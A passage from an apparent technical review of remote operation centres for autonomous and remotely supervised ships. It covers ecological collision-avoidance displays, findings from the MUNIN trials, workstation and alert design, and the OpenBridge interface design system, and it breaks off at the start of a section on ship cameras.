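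The designer should shade the two areas differently, perhaps solid for the wedge, where the ship would pass closer than the distance limit allows, and hatched for the area where it would cross ahead of the other vessel. Rule 15 permits crossing ahead when circumstances leave no better choice, and an operator in trouble needs to see that the option exists.

The wedge widens as the ships approach, so it also shows the operator how waiting reduces the options. After seven minutes, the range is about 2 miles, and the smallest sufficient turn has doubled to 59°. By then, slowing down works only if own ship drops to about 3 knots. The CPA figure doesn't show this change because it stays at zero throughout.

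In the fjord version, the encounter starts at a range of 1 mile, so any velocity that brings the ships closer breaks a 1-mile limit. The display would shade more than four-fifths of the diagram and be of little use. With a limit of a quarter of a mile, the smallest turn that keeps to it is 29° again. The company therefore has to choose a limit that suits the waters where the ship is sailing.

The calculation also assumes that own ship changes velocity instantly. A heavy ship may take several minutes to lose 5 knots, so a real display would have to use the ship's measured turning and stopping performance. Otherwise it would show the operator escape manoeuvres that the ship cannot make.

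### What happened when MUNIN moved the bridge ashore

The MUNIN researchers tested displays much closer to conventional practice. In *From desk to field*, Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) put four master mariners and a ship's engineer through five simulated scenarios in a prototype ROC. The operator monitored six ships, each with its own dashboard of nine panels covering topics such as sailing. Each panel had a green, yellow or red flag, so the operator had 54 flags to watch, along with a sea chart, a weather chart and a display for steering and speed.

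One operator missed an alarm while busy with other tasks. The alarms made no sound, and a participant said that without audio "we probably would miss it". Some alarms came too late because their thresholds were badly chosen. Participants could not tell how a situation was developing because a flag did not show the limit it referred to or how fast the ship was approaching it. One recalled feeling no urgency.

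Ecological interface design addresses this last weakness. A flag shows only that a value has crossed a limit, whereas an ecological display shows the value, the limit and the shrinking gap between them. Such a display would not have replaced sound, however.

Man's thesis also reports from these trials that frequent switching could leave an operator mistaken about which ship was on the screen. It adds that the captain, whom a supervisor called in when the operator asked for help, also struggled to understand the situation and became the weakest link in the team. A list of information needs based on the operator alone would omit what the captain needs to catch up after arriving late.

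A later MUNIN study, *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* (Man, Weber and colleagues, 2018), used better equipment, with a prototype built on a complete ship's bridge system. Six participants each supervised six simulated cargo ships through four scenarios, in random order. Their main task was to avoid collisions by finding and identifying other traffic with radar and AIS. They also had to diagnose alarms and decide whether they were false. The researchers triggered some alarms by hand, recorded the participants' behaviour and asked them to rate their own situation awareness.

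Man and colleagues report that, even with reliable instruments, operators made decisions slowly, were limited in what they could perceive, lost ship sense and showed automation bias, which is the tendency to accept what an automated system shows without enough checking. According to Man's thesis, participants who met the same unidentified object took different actions. Nobody had a collision, but the outcome seems to have depended too much on the individual operator. The lack of regulations for remote operation contributed to these differences, so better screens alone would not have made the participants act alike.

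Man and colleagues drew an "ecological lesson": a radar display works on a bridge partly because the navigator can check it against the view outside and the ship's motion. An operator ashore cannot do this, so the designer has to analyse the work again in its new setting instead of assuming that proven equipment will still be good enough.

This conclusion is convincing as a criticism of copying the bridge, but the study gives much less support to the proposed ecological display. With six participants and no alternative display for comparison, it cannot show that an ecological display would have made decisions faster or more consistent. Some of the difficulties may also have come from supervising six ships at once, regardless of the display.

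### Objections to the method

The most practical objection is the amount of work. Procee and colleagues' paper is the first of a planned series. It covers only collision avoidance, leaves grounding for later and stops before designing or testing a display. A company opening an ROC next year will not wait for the rest. But it could analyse a single route in much less time, because a ferry that always crosses the same fjord meets a small set of shoals, quays and traffic patterns. The effort is harder to justify for survey craft that work in different waters every month.

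Analysts also disagree about how to classify items. The table above places the COLREGs among values and priorities, whereas Procee and colleagues treat them as a function, a means of keeping a safe distance. This difference can change the display. A designer who regards the rules as a priority may mark every course that breaks them, while one who regards them as a means may draw only the safe distance. The disagreement is a reason to have a second analyst and some working navigators check the result. It doesn't favour either method, because task analysts face the same problem when they decide which decisions to list.

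A more serious objection is that a display of limits can hide the automation's own faults. The computer draws the wedge from tracks, so an object that the sensors have missed has no wedge. Suppose the undetected yacht on bearing 030° is stopped 2 miles away. If the system had detected it, the display would block every course from north to 060°, and the smallest safe turn to starboard would be 60°. Instead, the display marks a turn straight towards the yacht as safe. This may be even worse than a plain radar screen, because unshaded space suggests that the water is clear.

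The display and the collision avoidance system may also use different limits. If the software accepts a CPA of half a mile, it may turn only 15°, and the dot will stop inside a wedge that the designer drew for 1 mile. The operator then cannot tell whether the system has a fault or is using a different limit.

Air traffic researchers have worked on this second problem. *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* describes an ecological display for rerouting aircraft that also shows the constraints guiding an experimental path-planning algorithm. A ship's display could likewise draw the limits that the ship's software uses, so that the operator could judge whether the plan respects them. But a display that takes both its limits and its tracks from the software will repeat the software's errors, so the missed yacht would still not appear. To notice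 it, the operator needs evidence that has not passed through the same processing, such as the raw radar picture or live video.

This objection also shows why the two kinds of analysis work better together. The work domain analysis supplies the wedge, and Van de Merwe's task analysis adds the status of the sensors, without which the operator cannot know how far to trust the empty part of the diagram.

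There is little direct evidence from ships that ecological displays help operators. Fay and colleagues cite research from other fields in which these displays reduced workload, but they present their own design as a hypothesis. Saghafian, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, searched for empirical maritime studies that applied human-factors or human-centred design principles. Of the 26 papers they read in full, only eight met their criteria, including the 2018 MUNIN study. Judging by their descriptions, none of the eight compares an ecological display with an ordinary one. The case for showing an operator the forbidden region rests on geometry, results from other industries and the failures of conventional displays ashore. That is enough to justify building a prototype, but not removing the CPA figures that operators already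 know how to use.

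## Arranging the room, the screens and the alerts

The wedge diagram, radar picture, chart and camera views for one ship fill a desk. An operator with five ships cannot keep five copies of everything in view, so the designer must decide what stays visible for every ship, what appears only when a ship needs attention, and how the operator moves between the two. Most descriptions of working centres come from the companies that run or equip them, and cover the furniture better than how well the operators perform.

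### What the centres have built

Massterly, a joint venture of Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, manages a centre in Horten, Norway. The centre had recently grown to five workstations when Kongsberg Maritime announced in 2024 that the chief engineer's job on three ships, Yara Birkeland, Marit and Therese, would move there. Massterly won approval for this arrangement on one vessel in July 2025 and on two vessels per operator that October, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. A three-vessel trial began in February 2026, with one technician ashore and bridge crews still aboard. The trial covers power, ballast and deck machinery, so it doesn't show that one person can navigate three ships through traffic.

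The technician's screens show the ships' own alarms, camera feeds and layout drawings, along with some new visualisations. In 2024 Kongsberg Maritime promised an "aggregated view" of all three ships at all times and a "high attention mode" for a ship that needs help. Workboat365 lists vessel dashboards, "traffic light" displays and full fleet monitoring as the project's next phase, so part of what Kongsberg promised was unfinished when the trial began.

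Marine News (2023) describes Ocean Infinity's centre in Southampton as it was in January 2023, equipped but not yet staffed. Pods called "bridges", each with a helmsman's seat, line the edge of the room and hold up to 20 operators. Captains and other managers have desks on a raised platform further in, and observers can perch slightly behind and to the side of an operator. The design firm Mima put lights and dashboard screens at the entrance to each pod to show supporting staff where to look.

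In 2021 the company planned for 20 operators to control 17 crewless ships from this building, according to ASIS International's *Robotic Vessels Roam the Seas*. The company has since put crewed survey ships into service, and Offshore Energy's *Ocean Infinity takes delivery of final survey vessel* reports that the shore centre controls their robotic equipment.

The survey company Fugro spreads the work over several sites. Fugro's *Deploying uncrewed surface vessels for subsea inspection and survey* reports that its network of centres controls five 12-metre Blue Essence vessels around the clock. On one North Sea inspection, staff in the Netherlands and Aberdeen controlled a vessel and its underwater robot, according to the trade journal JPT. OMS instead put vessel pilots, surveyors and project teams in a single room in Singapore. MarineLink reports that the centre passed an inspection against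 an industry recommended practice for ROCs, but does not give the number of desks, screens or vessels per pilot.

Man and Persson, who work for the equipment maker ABB, visited an unnamed ROC with up to 13 screens at one workstation. Navigation, power management, alarms, cameras and communications ran on separate displays, which worked in different ways.

| Centre | What its owner or visitors describe | What was a plan or promise |
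|---|---|---|
| Massterly, Horten | Five workstations; one technician for machinery on three crewed ships; alarms and cameras copied from each ship | Fleet dashboards and "traffic light" displays |
| Ocean Infinity, Southampton | Pods for up to 20 operators; office desks on a platform; dashboards at pod entrances | 17 crewless ships under 20 operators |
| Fugro, several sites | Five small crewless vessels under round-the-clock control; one job shared between two countries | Simpler, standardised controls at sea and ashore, which Fugro (2022) was exploring |
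| OMS, Singapore | Pilots, surveyors and project teams in one room | Several vessels at work in different places |

### A bridge or an office

A desk that copies a ship's bridge suits people who trained on one. Massterly's technician said the first three-ship shift felt "almost like standing on the bridge". In sales slides included in the ARPA project's *Remote Operation Centre*, Kongsberg gives regulation and a familiar environment as reasons to keep conventional ship systems on the desk. A copied bridge also makes sense for direct steering, and a laboratory at the Norwegian university NTNU even has a cockpit with a 225-degree display, according to the Ocean Autonomy Cluster.

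A layout copied from a ship's bridge has a drawback, because a bridge serves one ship. An office desk with ordinary monitors is easier to rearrange, and it suits someone who spends most of the watch confirming that nothing is wrong. Ocean Infinity's room has both, with pods for operators and desks for the people who oversee them. Dividing the room by task seems more sensible than using one style for everyone. But a pod that shuts out distraction also cuts the operator off from colleagues, and the lights at the entrance only partly make up for that.

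### How many ships to a desk

Giving every ship its own desk would remove most of the risk of confusing one ship with another, but also most of the savings. One ROC operator told Man and Persson that its business model relied largely on cutting crew costs, which it put at 50 to 60 per cent of operating costs on short routes. Another company envisaged two navigators and an engineer for four to six ships.

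The usual layout is a fleet view of all the ships with a detail view of one. Whether the fleet view is enough on its own depends on the waters the ships are in. Suppose an operator checks six ships in turn for 30 seconds each, and so returns to each ship two and a half minutes after leaving it. In the fjord version of the crossing encounter, the ships start 1 nautical mile apart and three and a half minutes from collision. If the target comes round a headland just as the operator looks away, about a minute is left when the operator looks back. The ships are then about 540 metres apart, and a 30° turn would clear the target by only 140 metres. In the open-water version, the operator would still have more than 11 minutes after the same gap.

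An operator monitoring ships in a fjord, then, needs either alerts that interrupt the scan or fewer ships. Porathe recalls that MUNIN's researchers envisaged six ships per operator on an empty ocean, fewer in complex waters and probably one during mooring. Porathe also suggests scheduling a mix of these conditions into each operator's watch, and giving the ship's software the operator's expected response time.

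A shared wall display helps most when someone has to join in late. At one centre Man and Persson visited, a backup operator watches the fleet whenever a critical event on one ship occupies the main operator. Participants thought this arrangement could be fragile with more ships. A wall display would let the backup follow events before being called, but it has room for only a few large items, and a colleague in another country can't see it. It is probably better to start with a shared list on every operator's own screen, showing each ship's state and who is responsible for it, because this would work for colleagues both in the room and abroad.

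### Levers or software

Dan Hook, Ocean Infinity's chief technology officer, told ASIS International that joysticks, buttons and dials tend to fit one kind of robot, whereas a station controlled entirely through software can work with any kind. Man and Persson, however, heard a concern about steering ships from tablets, which offer limited precision and no tactile feedback.

Levers have another drawback when one desk serves several ships. If the operator leaves a lever at full ahead for one ship and then selects another that is slowly approaching a quay, the lever's position no longer matches the engine setting. The designer needs either motor-driven levers that move to match the selected ship, or software that ignores the lever until the operator has moved it to the matching position.

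Porathe proposes a reasonable compromise. Operators would normally set a heading and speed or drag waypoints on a chart, because they may have lost the skill to steer. In an emergency, they would use a joystick, pressing a button on top to take manual control.

### A workstation for five ferries

Yang's master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries* (2026), describes a complete workstation that Yang designed for Cstrider, a project on autonomous ferries in Gothenburg. The operator watches five ferries and can hold or stop them but cannot steer them.

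The left screen, a 34-inch ultrawide monitor, covers the whole fleet. Most of it is a map of the river corridor showing the ferries, quays and routes, and a list of ferries runs down the side. Ferries with problems stand out. The 27-inch right screen is for dealing with one event at a time. It has a queue of cases, an explanation of the selected case, the supporting evidence and a bar of possible responses along the bottom. Five 24-inch screens each show one ferry's route progress, cameras, battery and recent events. These five screens are read-only and have no buttons.

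An early draft had buttons on several screens, and Yang found it unclear which screens were for watching and which for acting. Putting the commands on one screen solved this.

Suppose one ferry's positioning becomes unreliable. The left screen highlights the ferry, and a case appears in the queue on the right screen. When the operator opens the case, that screen shows the affected stretch of river, nearby traffic, the expected delay, and what the system recommends and why. The operator might let the ferry continue with restrictions, hold it, call it, or escalate the case. Afterwards the screen shows whether the command is pending, accepted, executed or rejected, and a timeline records each step.

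Normal departures never enter the queue. Staff aboard check that the ferry is ready, and the operator can veto a departure but does not have to approve it. This is a good decision because someone who approves a hundred safe departures a day will soon approve them without looking.

Two participants from the Cstrider project reviewed the prototype. They could follow the general division between the screens, but they found some text too small, some colours unclear and some buttons hard to distinguish from plain information. They also noticed that details on the left and right screens did not always match. Both participants already knew the project, and the review included no live simulation or comparison with another design, so it does not show whether an operator could use the layout under pressure.

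The review did not test one weakness of the design. The queue holds only cases the system has raised, so an object the sensors have missed will not appear there. The operator might spot it in a camera view on one of the small screens, but would then have to select that ferry on the left screen and act on the right one. Keeping the small screens free of buttons prevents stray commands but delays the operator by some seconds in this situation.

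The emergency stop is in the response bar, apart from the routine buttons. The left screen also offers "protected emergency access", which partly departs from the rule that commands belong on the right. Yang argues that labels should describe what will happen, but "E-stop" does not, because a ship keeps moving after its engine stops. A ship that slows steadily from 12 knots to a stop in three minutes travels another 550 metres. In the fjord case above, the crossing point is only about 380 metres ahead when the operator looks back a minute before the collision, so the ship would coast through it. "Stop engine" and "hold position" are different commands and need separate buttons.

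An on-screen stop also fails if the screen freezes, and the MASS Code calls for an override that is independent of the system it overrides. A physical button can provide that independence if its wiring and its path to the ship are separate. With five ships, the safest arrangement is probably five guarded buttons, each labelled with a ship's name and fixed in place on the desk, because a single button that acts on whichever ship is selected can stop the wrong one.

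### Ranking and grouping alerts

Ships already produce more alerts than their crews can easily handle. Lloyd's Register (2024) interviewed watchkeepers and analysed alarm data aboard ships, and found that many separate alarm requirements have unintended consequences when combined on one ship. On one hybrid ferry that Man and Persson visited, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mostly because of failed battery sensors. On another, a blackout could set off hundreds of alarms at once. A centre that copies every ship's alarms ashore gives one person the alarms from several ships.

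Yang ranks alerts by what the operator has to do. "Info" means know about it, "caution" means watch, "warning" means decide within a set time and "critical" means act now. This is clearer than ranking by technical severity, although the names will confuse some operators. The level above "warning" is called "alarm" on a ship's bridge, and there is little reason to teach former navigators a new word.

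Alert levels alone cannot determine which of two collision warnings comes first, and ranking them by TCPA can give the wrong order. For example, suppose a cargo ship and a ferry, both supervised, are each in a right-angle crossing with a target. All the vessels are moving at 12 knots, and the CPA in each crossing is zero. The cargo ship must keep 1 nautical mile clear of its target, which is 2.5 miles away. The ferry must keep a quarter of a mile clear of its target, which is 1.5 miles away. To avoid turning more than 60°, each ship must turn before the range falls to twice its required distance. The ferry has the shorter TCPA, but the cargo ship must turn sooner.

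| | TCPA (minutes) | Time left to start a 60° turn (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Ferry | 5.3 | 3.5 |

A queue sorted by TCPA puts the ferry first, although the cargo ship needs a decision in half the time. A heavy hull also responds slowly, which makes its deadline earlier still. The queue should therefore sort by the time left to act. Porathe's sketch of an alarm screen is similar, with a dial that counts down to when the ship will manoeuvre by itself.

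That screen is for an operator who has been idle or busy elsewhere and has to catch up fast. A chime sounds, and an orange border marks the alert as a warning. An icon shows the type of encounter and the other ship's aspect. Next to the icon, the screen shows the weather, the system's short analysis, the action it recommends and alternatives the operator can choose with a click. Porathe admits that all this relies on the software interpreting the situation correctly, which it will not always do.

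Grouping alerts by cause gives the operator fewer entries to read. If a blackout sets off 300 alarms, the operator needs one entry for the blackout, under the ship's name, with the 300 alarms listed beneath it. A separate fault, such as a fire, could be hidden in the same group, so an alert with a different cause should always open a new entry.

Alerts also need grouping over time. Between five and nine one morning in 2019, the generators on the cruise ship Viking Sky gave 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. According to Porathe, engine control room staff acknowledged each alarm, and it cleared within seconds. That afternoon the generators shut down in a storm, and the ship drifted to within a ship's length of grounding. Each alarm looked trivial by itself, but a single line reading "low oil, 18 times in four hours, all generators" would have been much harder to dismiss.

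Acknowledging an alert should mean only that someone has seen it. The alert should stay on the screen until the problem is over, with the name of the person handling it. If nobody acknowledges the alert in time, it should go to the backup operator. A button to acknowledge everything at once may be tolerable aboard one ship, but in an ROC it could silence an unread alarm from another ship.

### Acting on the wrong ship, or on none

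The mix-ups between ships seen in the MUNIN trials could also happen at the Horten centre, because Marit and Therese are a pair and, according to Kongsberg, sail the same route between Horten and Moss.

Yang's layout shows how the error could happen. The operator is working on ferry 2 on the right screen when ferry 4's small screen shows a passenger in trouble at the quay. To hold ferry 4, the operator turns back to the right screen and presses "Hold Departure", but that screen still shows ferry 2. The command therefore holds ferry 2 at its quay, and ferry 4 leaves.

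Switching the right screen automatically to the ship with the most urgent alert would prevent this, but the screen could change just as the operator is about to press a button for ferry 2, so that the command goes to ferry 4. The research project SEAMLESS plans similar automatic switching. Krogness reports that its screens show only the most critical information in normal running and reconfigure when a ship has a problem. A queue that re-sorts itself carries the same danger, because the row under the cursor can change just before the click.

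Several precautions would help:

- Every command button names its ship, so "Hold Departure" becomes "Hold ferry 4".
- A new alert appears in the queue but does not replace the case on the screen until the operator opens it.
- Each ship keeps the same name, position and symbol on every screen. The mismatches that Yang's reviewers found are therefore more serious than small text.
- The ship's own screen confirms the command, so that a mistake shows up within seconds.

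None of these has a serious drawback, except that the second relies on the operator to notice an urgent alert. Such an alert therefore needs a sound, preferably a voice that gives the ship's name, because if five ships shared the same chime, the operator couldn't tell which one it was for.

Operators also miss alerts because they have learned to ignore a source that is wrong half the time, or because they are busy with another ship. Suppose each ship needs the operator's full attention for 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With three ships, two or more need it at once for about three and a half minutes in an eight-hour watch. With six ships, the overlap is nearly 16 minutes, more than four times as long.

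When several ships have problems at once, SEAMLESS would transfer responsibility to another crew. This works if the problems are unrelated, but fog or a failed satellite link can affect every ship in an area, which may include the other crew's ships. A centre that bases its number of backup operators on average workload will have too few when many ships need help at once.

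## Building consistent screens with OpenBridge

An operator who switches from one ship to another may also have to switch between different suppliers' interfaces. One company might make the radar display, another the power management screen and a third the camera viewer, each with its own icons, colours and menus. The workstation with up to 13 screens that Man and Persson visited had this problem.

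Inconsistent interfaces were a problem on ships' bridges before they were one in remote operation centres. Mallam (2019), in *Regulations for the Design of Ship Bridges*, cites a count of more than 30 brands on a single bridge, with little or no coordination between their interfaces. Maritime pilots are the worst affected because they face a new mix of equipment on every shift, according to Nordby (2020), in *How OpenBridge seeks to improve maritime workplaces*. A remote operator is in a similar position, but can change ships with a click. Suppose a green ring means "software steering" on one supplier's screen and "all sensors working" on another's. An operator in a hurry could mistake the second for the first and fail to take control of a ship that nothing is steering.

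OpenBridge tries to solve this with a design system, which is a shared library of interface components, symbols and colours with rules for using them. Any supplier can build from it free of charge.

### Who makes it and who pays

OpenBridge comes from the Oslo School of Architecture and Design, where its founder, the interaction designer Kjetil Nordby, runs the Ocean Industries Concept Lab. The Norwegian Research Council and the EU have funded the research projects behind it since 2017, according to OpenBridge's *Industrial User Interface design system*. In *Open user interface architecture for digital multivendor ship bridge systems*, Nordby, Mallam and Lützhöft (2019) proposed separating the role of the integrator, who assembles the bridge, from that of the vendors, who supply its parts. In an ROC, the integrator could set the colours, alert list and window layout for the whole desk, and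 each vendor would supply an application that fits.

The lab launched OpenBridge in March 2020, and more than 300 maritime companies registered for access within six months, according to the Marine-Pilots.com page *Ocean Industries Concept Lab*. The companies received mainly drawings and guidelines. Bø (2020) published some open code that August in *openbridge-web-components*, but years later many companies were still programming the same components separately.

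To share that cost, the lab and its partners planned a joint industry project starting in January 2025. Under OpenBridge's published terms, a company would pay between 20,000 and 250,000 Norwegian kroner (about €1,760 to €22,000), depending on how much it expected to use the code. Members can list the components they want most, and the developers use these lists to set their priorities. OpenBridge Components AS organises the project. The lead developer, Torstein Aarseth Bø, owns the company, and he and Nordby make up its board.

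This arrangement is cheap for members, but it means components for ROCs will be developed early only if paying members ask for them. Relying on two people is also a risk for software that may stay in service for decades. The open licence reduces that risk, since anyone could continue developing the code if the company closed.

In April 2026 the project released 200 coded components to the public, with backing from more than 40 partners, according to MarineLink's *OpenBridge Open-Source Code Library Designed to Boost Shipping Safety* (2026). OpenBridge describes version 1.0.0 of the library as stable.

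OpenBridge planned to change the licence shortly after that version. Each new release would spend its first six months under the AGPL, which generally requires a company that distributes software built on the code to publish its own source code. The release would then move to the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such requirement. Sponsors would get the Apache terms immediately.

Under the plan, a company that makes closed software and does not sponsor the project might have to wait six months for a safety fix or write its own, because a correction to a faulty component is also a new release. Exempting safety fixes from the delay would solve this.

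### What the library contains

OpenBridge has three main parts. The application framework covers what nearly every program needs, such as page navigation, alerts, dimming, settings and help. The general components include buttons, menus and similar controls. Specialised modules add maritime instruments, map and dashboard parts, automation symbols, graphs, augmented reality overlays and more than 1,500 icons.

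The design guideline has more than 6,000 variants, which probably include the same button in several sizes and states. The 200 coded components therefore cover a larger share of the guideline than 200 out of 6,000, though OpenBridge does not give the exact share.

The colours come in four palettes (bright, day, dusk and night), and one setting switches the whole screen between them. On a bridge, the night palette protects the navigator's ability to see out of the window in the dark. An operator ashore doesn't need to look out for the ship, so the palette should suit the lighting in the room. If each screen instead followed the time of day at its ship, the same warning could appear in different shades on neighbouring screens.

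The designs are files for Figma, a web-based drawing tool. OpenBridge's *Design resources* recommends version 6.1 and directs designers to worked cases for the rules on layout, spacing and grids. OpenBridge has published cases on instruments, automation, small screens, alerts and the general structure of an application.

OpenBridge's *Alerts, BAM & CAM* matters most for an operator with several ships. It follows the bridge alert management standard that the MASS Code's chapter on alerts builds on. Under IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management*, a central display can show alerts singly or in groups, so that the bridge team can identify an abnormal situation immediately. *Alerts, BAM & CAM* also proposes putting alert history, blocking and "shelving" (setting an alert aside for a time) into ordinary applications.

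Shelving would help when a failed battery sensor raises the same false alarm every few minutes, but it could also have hidden the low-oil alarms on the Viking Sky. In an ROC, a shelved alert should therefore stay visible in a short list that shows the ship's name, who shelved the alert and when it will return. Shelving an alert on one ship should never silence the same alert on another.

### Assembling a status and plan panel

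Suppose a designer wants a small panel that shows the state of one supervised ship and what it is about to do. In the crossing encounter, own ship steers north at 12 knots, and its software plans to turn 30° to starboard in two minutes. By then the range will have fallen from 4 to about 3.4 nautical miles, so the CPA after the turn will be 3.4 × sin 15°, or about 0.9 miles.

The designer installs the component and icon libraries in Figma, studies the cases and then places the parts.

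| Part of the panel | What it shows in this encounter | From OpenBridge | Left to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top bar | Ship's name; "Software steering" | Bar, menus, dimming | A reliable signal of who or what has control |
| Sensors and link | Radar working; camera 2 lost; data 1 second old | Icons and colours | The age at which data counts as stale |
| Present motion | Heading 000°, 12 knots | Instruments | The ship's data |
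| Plan | "Turn to 030° in 2 min, pass astern at 0.9 miles" | Text styles, map parts, buttons | The plan and a way to draw it |
| Alerts | Risk of collision, target to starboard | Alert elements | The threshold, and the ranking against other ships' alerts |

A programmer then rebuilds the drawing in code. In OpenBridge's instructions for a 2025 pre-release, the programmer installs the package, loads the file of colours, chooses a palette by setting one attribute, adds the Noto Sans font and imports each component. A single tag then puts the top bar on the page.

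This produces a tidy but empty panel. The programmer still has to connect each field to the ship's data, and most of the decisions that affect safety are made at this step. A figure of "CPA 0.9" is dangerous if the operator takes it for the present CPA, which is zero. The programmer has to decide how to label that figure and what the panel should do if the software cancels the turn 30 seconds before it is due, because a component library can't settle either question.

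The plan row is the weakest because OpenBridge's summary of its modules does not mention a display for a planned avoidance manoeuvre, so the designer may have to draw one. OpenBridge invites designers to create missing components under its guidelines and share them. However, the plan row, which matters most in an encounter, will be the least standard part of the panel until other suppliers adopt the new component.

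### What OpenRemote set out to add

OpenBridge was first designed for ships' bridges, and the research project OpenRemote set out to extend it ashore. *Embracing open innovation in ROC workplace design* (Nordby, 2024) describes OpenRemote as a project with 22 partners that would adapt the library to desks on land, communication systems and work shared with automation. One aim was to let operators move between centres, or between a surface vessel and an underwater robot, without learning a new interface. Slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation whose ocean institute took part, name Kongsberg Maritime, Massterly, Fugro, DNV, Lloyd's Register and the Norwegian Maritime Authority among the partners. The last three help write or apply the rules, so their involvement should make the results easier to get approved.

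The slides give two main additions. The first is distributed situation awareness, which means that the knowledge needed to run an operation is spread across several people and systems. On the fjord ferry, an engineer ashore may know that the rudder is limited to half its angle, while the operator is watching the traffic and the software has already planned a turn. The displays therefore have to show the operator the rudder limit before the turn begins. The second, human-automation interaction, covers how people and software divide the work, including who has control and how the operator steps in. The project planned to set design requirements for both and then demonstrate them on workstations with equipment from several vendors.

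It is unclear how much of this has been added to the library. MarineLink reports that OpenBridge suits ROCs as well as bridges, but does not attribute any component to OpenRemote. The master's thesis *OpenRemote Beta* (2022), which predates Nordby's description of the project, started from OpenBridge and proposed an interface for monitoring several ships at once, transparent enough for the operator to see when to act. A design proposal still has to be developed into tested components, so a company planning a centre should check that the library has the parts it needs, such as an indicator of who has control.

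### Who uses it, and whether it helps

Fugro was an early partner ashore. In August 2022 it was exploring with the Oslo lab how OpenBridge could simplify controls from different suppliers. *Fugro & Ocean Industries Concept Lab Unify Offshore Control Systems* (2022), a press release in The Maritime Executive, predicted that standardised controls would "remove the potential for error", but no interface can do that. Fugro's innovation director for Europe reported better "business efficiencies" but gave no figures. It is also unclear from the release whether any Fugro operator was using the new screens in daily work.

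Kongsberg, Maritime Robotics, Norwegian Electric Systems and SEAM have shown OpenBridge in systems that include controls for crewless vessels and ROCs for large ships. The electronics maker JRC has moved its AlphaMINDS product to a layout based on OpenBridge 5.0. Two suppliers of general interface software also support OpenBridge. Beijer Electronics' *OpenBridge Design System* offers a free template, and Smart HMI's *OpenBridge 6 symbols in WebIQ* announces built-in symbols for the next release of its design tool.

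Users had downloaded the design files more than 7,000 times before the code came out. Downloads and product launches show that suppliers find the system useful, but they are poor evidence that operators work better with it.

OpenBridge claims that consistent interfaces shorten training, reduce human error and make operators more efficient, but its home page gives no data to support this. Nordby, Mallam and Lützhöft argue for their own proposal without measuring its effect on users. They rely on general research into human-computer interaction, in which consistency is a well-documented way to reduce errors. That research makes a benefit likely, but it doesn't show how much time an operator would save when changing ships.

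An article in the shipping magazine Hansa compares OpenBridge with aviation, where pilots can move between aircraft from the same manufacturer because the cockpits are so consistent. The comparison makes OpenBridge sound more consistent than it is, because Airbus controls how everything in its cockpits looks and behaves, while OpenBridge supplies parts to companies that each decide what their own buttons do. The article also makes a narrower, more plausible claim that someone who has learned one OpenBridge interface can apply basic skills, such as using its buttons, to others.

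Yang used OpenBridge for the visual and interaction design of a ferry workstation, but reviewers still found problems with its colours and buttons. Yang's own additions, rather than OpenBridge, may have caused these problems.

A fairly simple trial could measure the benefit. Every participant would learn one supplier's screen and then handle the crossing encounter on another supplier's. Half would use two OpenBridge screens, and the other half would use two screens with the same functions in the suppliers' own styles. If OpenBridge works as claimed, the first group should work faster and press fewer wrong buttons on the second screen.

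### Arguments over a shared design

The most important safety objection is that screens can look alike but behave differently. Suppose two suppliers use the same OpenBridge warning symbol, but one product warns when the CPA is below 1 nautical mile and the other when it is below 0.5. The planned turn in the example, which clears the target by 0.9 miles, would raise a warning only on the first product. An operator might check the limits on two unfamiliar screens, but would have no reason to if the screens looked identical. OpenBridge's framework standardises some behaviour, such as page navigation and the handling of alerts, but it can't ensure that two collision avoidance systems use the same limits.

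Even the look can vary, because suppliers adopt different versions of OpenBridge. OpenBridge recommends version 6.1 but says that several active projects still use 5.0, so two products at one desk could both follow OpenBridge yet look different. OpenBridge's *Frequently Asked Questions* also permits companies to apply their own branding but strongly encourages them to keep the core style.

Sharing components also means sharing their flaws. If an icon is easy to misread, every product that uses it has the same weakness, and an operator can't catch the mistake by comparing two suppliers' screens. To address this, OpenBridge relies on many companies and researchers examining an open design, and Nordby would set up a feedback loop for weaknesses found while building the components. These measures are better at finding flaws than at removing them from ships and centres. For example, inSCADA repackages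 the whole library as a bundle, so its users get a correction only after inSCADA has updated its copy.

Type approval also slows corrections. Bridge equipment generally needs this certificate, which confirms that a particular product meets the rules. For example, DNV GL (now DNV) certified Kongsberg's K-Bridge alert management system with software version 7.1.4. The hardware is certified separately, and the system's certificate may become invalid after any significant design change. A maker that replaces its alert components may therefore have to return to the classification society for approval.

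OpenBridge develops its library in line with IEC 62288 and IMO's guidelines, but accepts that its users are responsible for making each application meet the rules for its own type and area. It does not yet offer a service to check products, though it expects that there will be one. inSCADA labels the entire library "IEC 62288 compliant". A buyer should not rely on that label, because a designer can combine compliant parts into a display that fails, for instance by leaving out the age of the data.

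Finally, suppliers compete on their interfaces. ABB's *Human-centered bridge design is on course with AX Bridge* (2026) promotes a single interface for ABB's own propulsion and positioning controls. Its levers push back when the propulsion units are at an inefficient angle, and the back-up system uses the same screens as normal operation. A company that makes the levers, software and screens can integrate them more easily than several companies sharing a library. *Chasing the end user perspective in bridge design* describes how Rolls-Royce Marine also redesigned an entire bridge, from consoles to software.

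OpenBridge argues that shared buttons and menus free each company's designers to work on advanced features, where competition is more useful. Kongsberg's position supports this argument. The company took over Rolls-Royce Marine, and its maritime president now calls OpenBridge "the leading open design system for advanced maritime workstations". Most centres that supervise ships with different equipment also cannot equip a desk from a single supplier. Their contracts could specify the OpenBridge version, the names of the alert levels and exactly what each command does, and let suppliers compete on the rest.

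## Using camera video, augmented reality and virtual bridges

Live video can show the operator an object that the ship's software has missed, such as the yacht without AIS. Whether the operator sees it there depends on the cameras, the link, the display and any augmented reality (AR), which is computer graphics aligned with objects in a real or video view.

### From the camera to the desk

A ship needs several cameras to cover the whole horizon. A system from Harbin Engineering University in China has eight to 12 cameras per unit, for visible light and far infrared, according to India Seatrade News. More pixels per degree of horizon let an operator see smaller objects.

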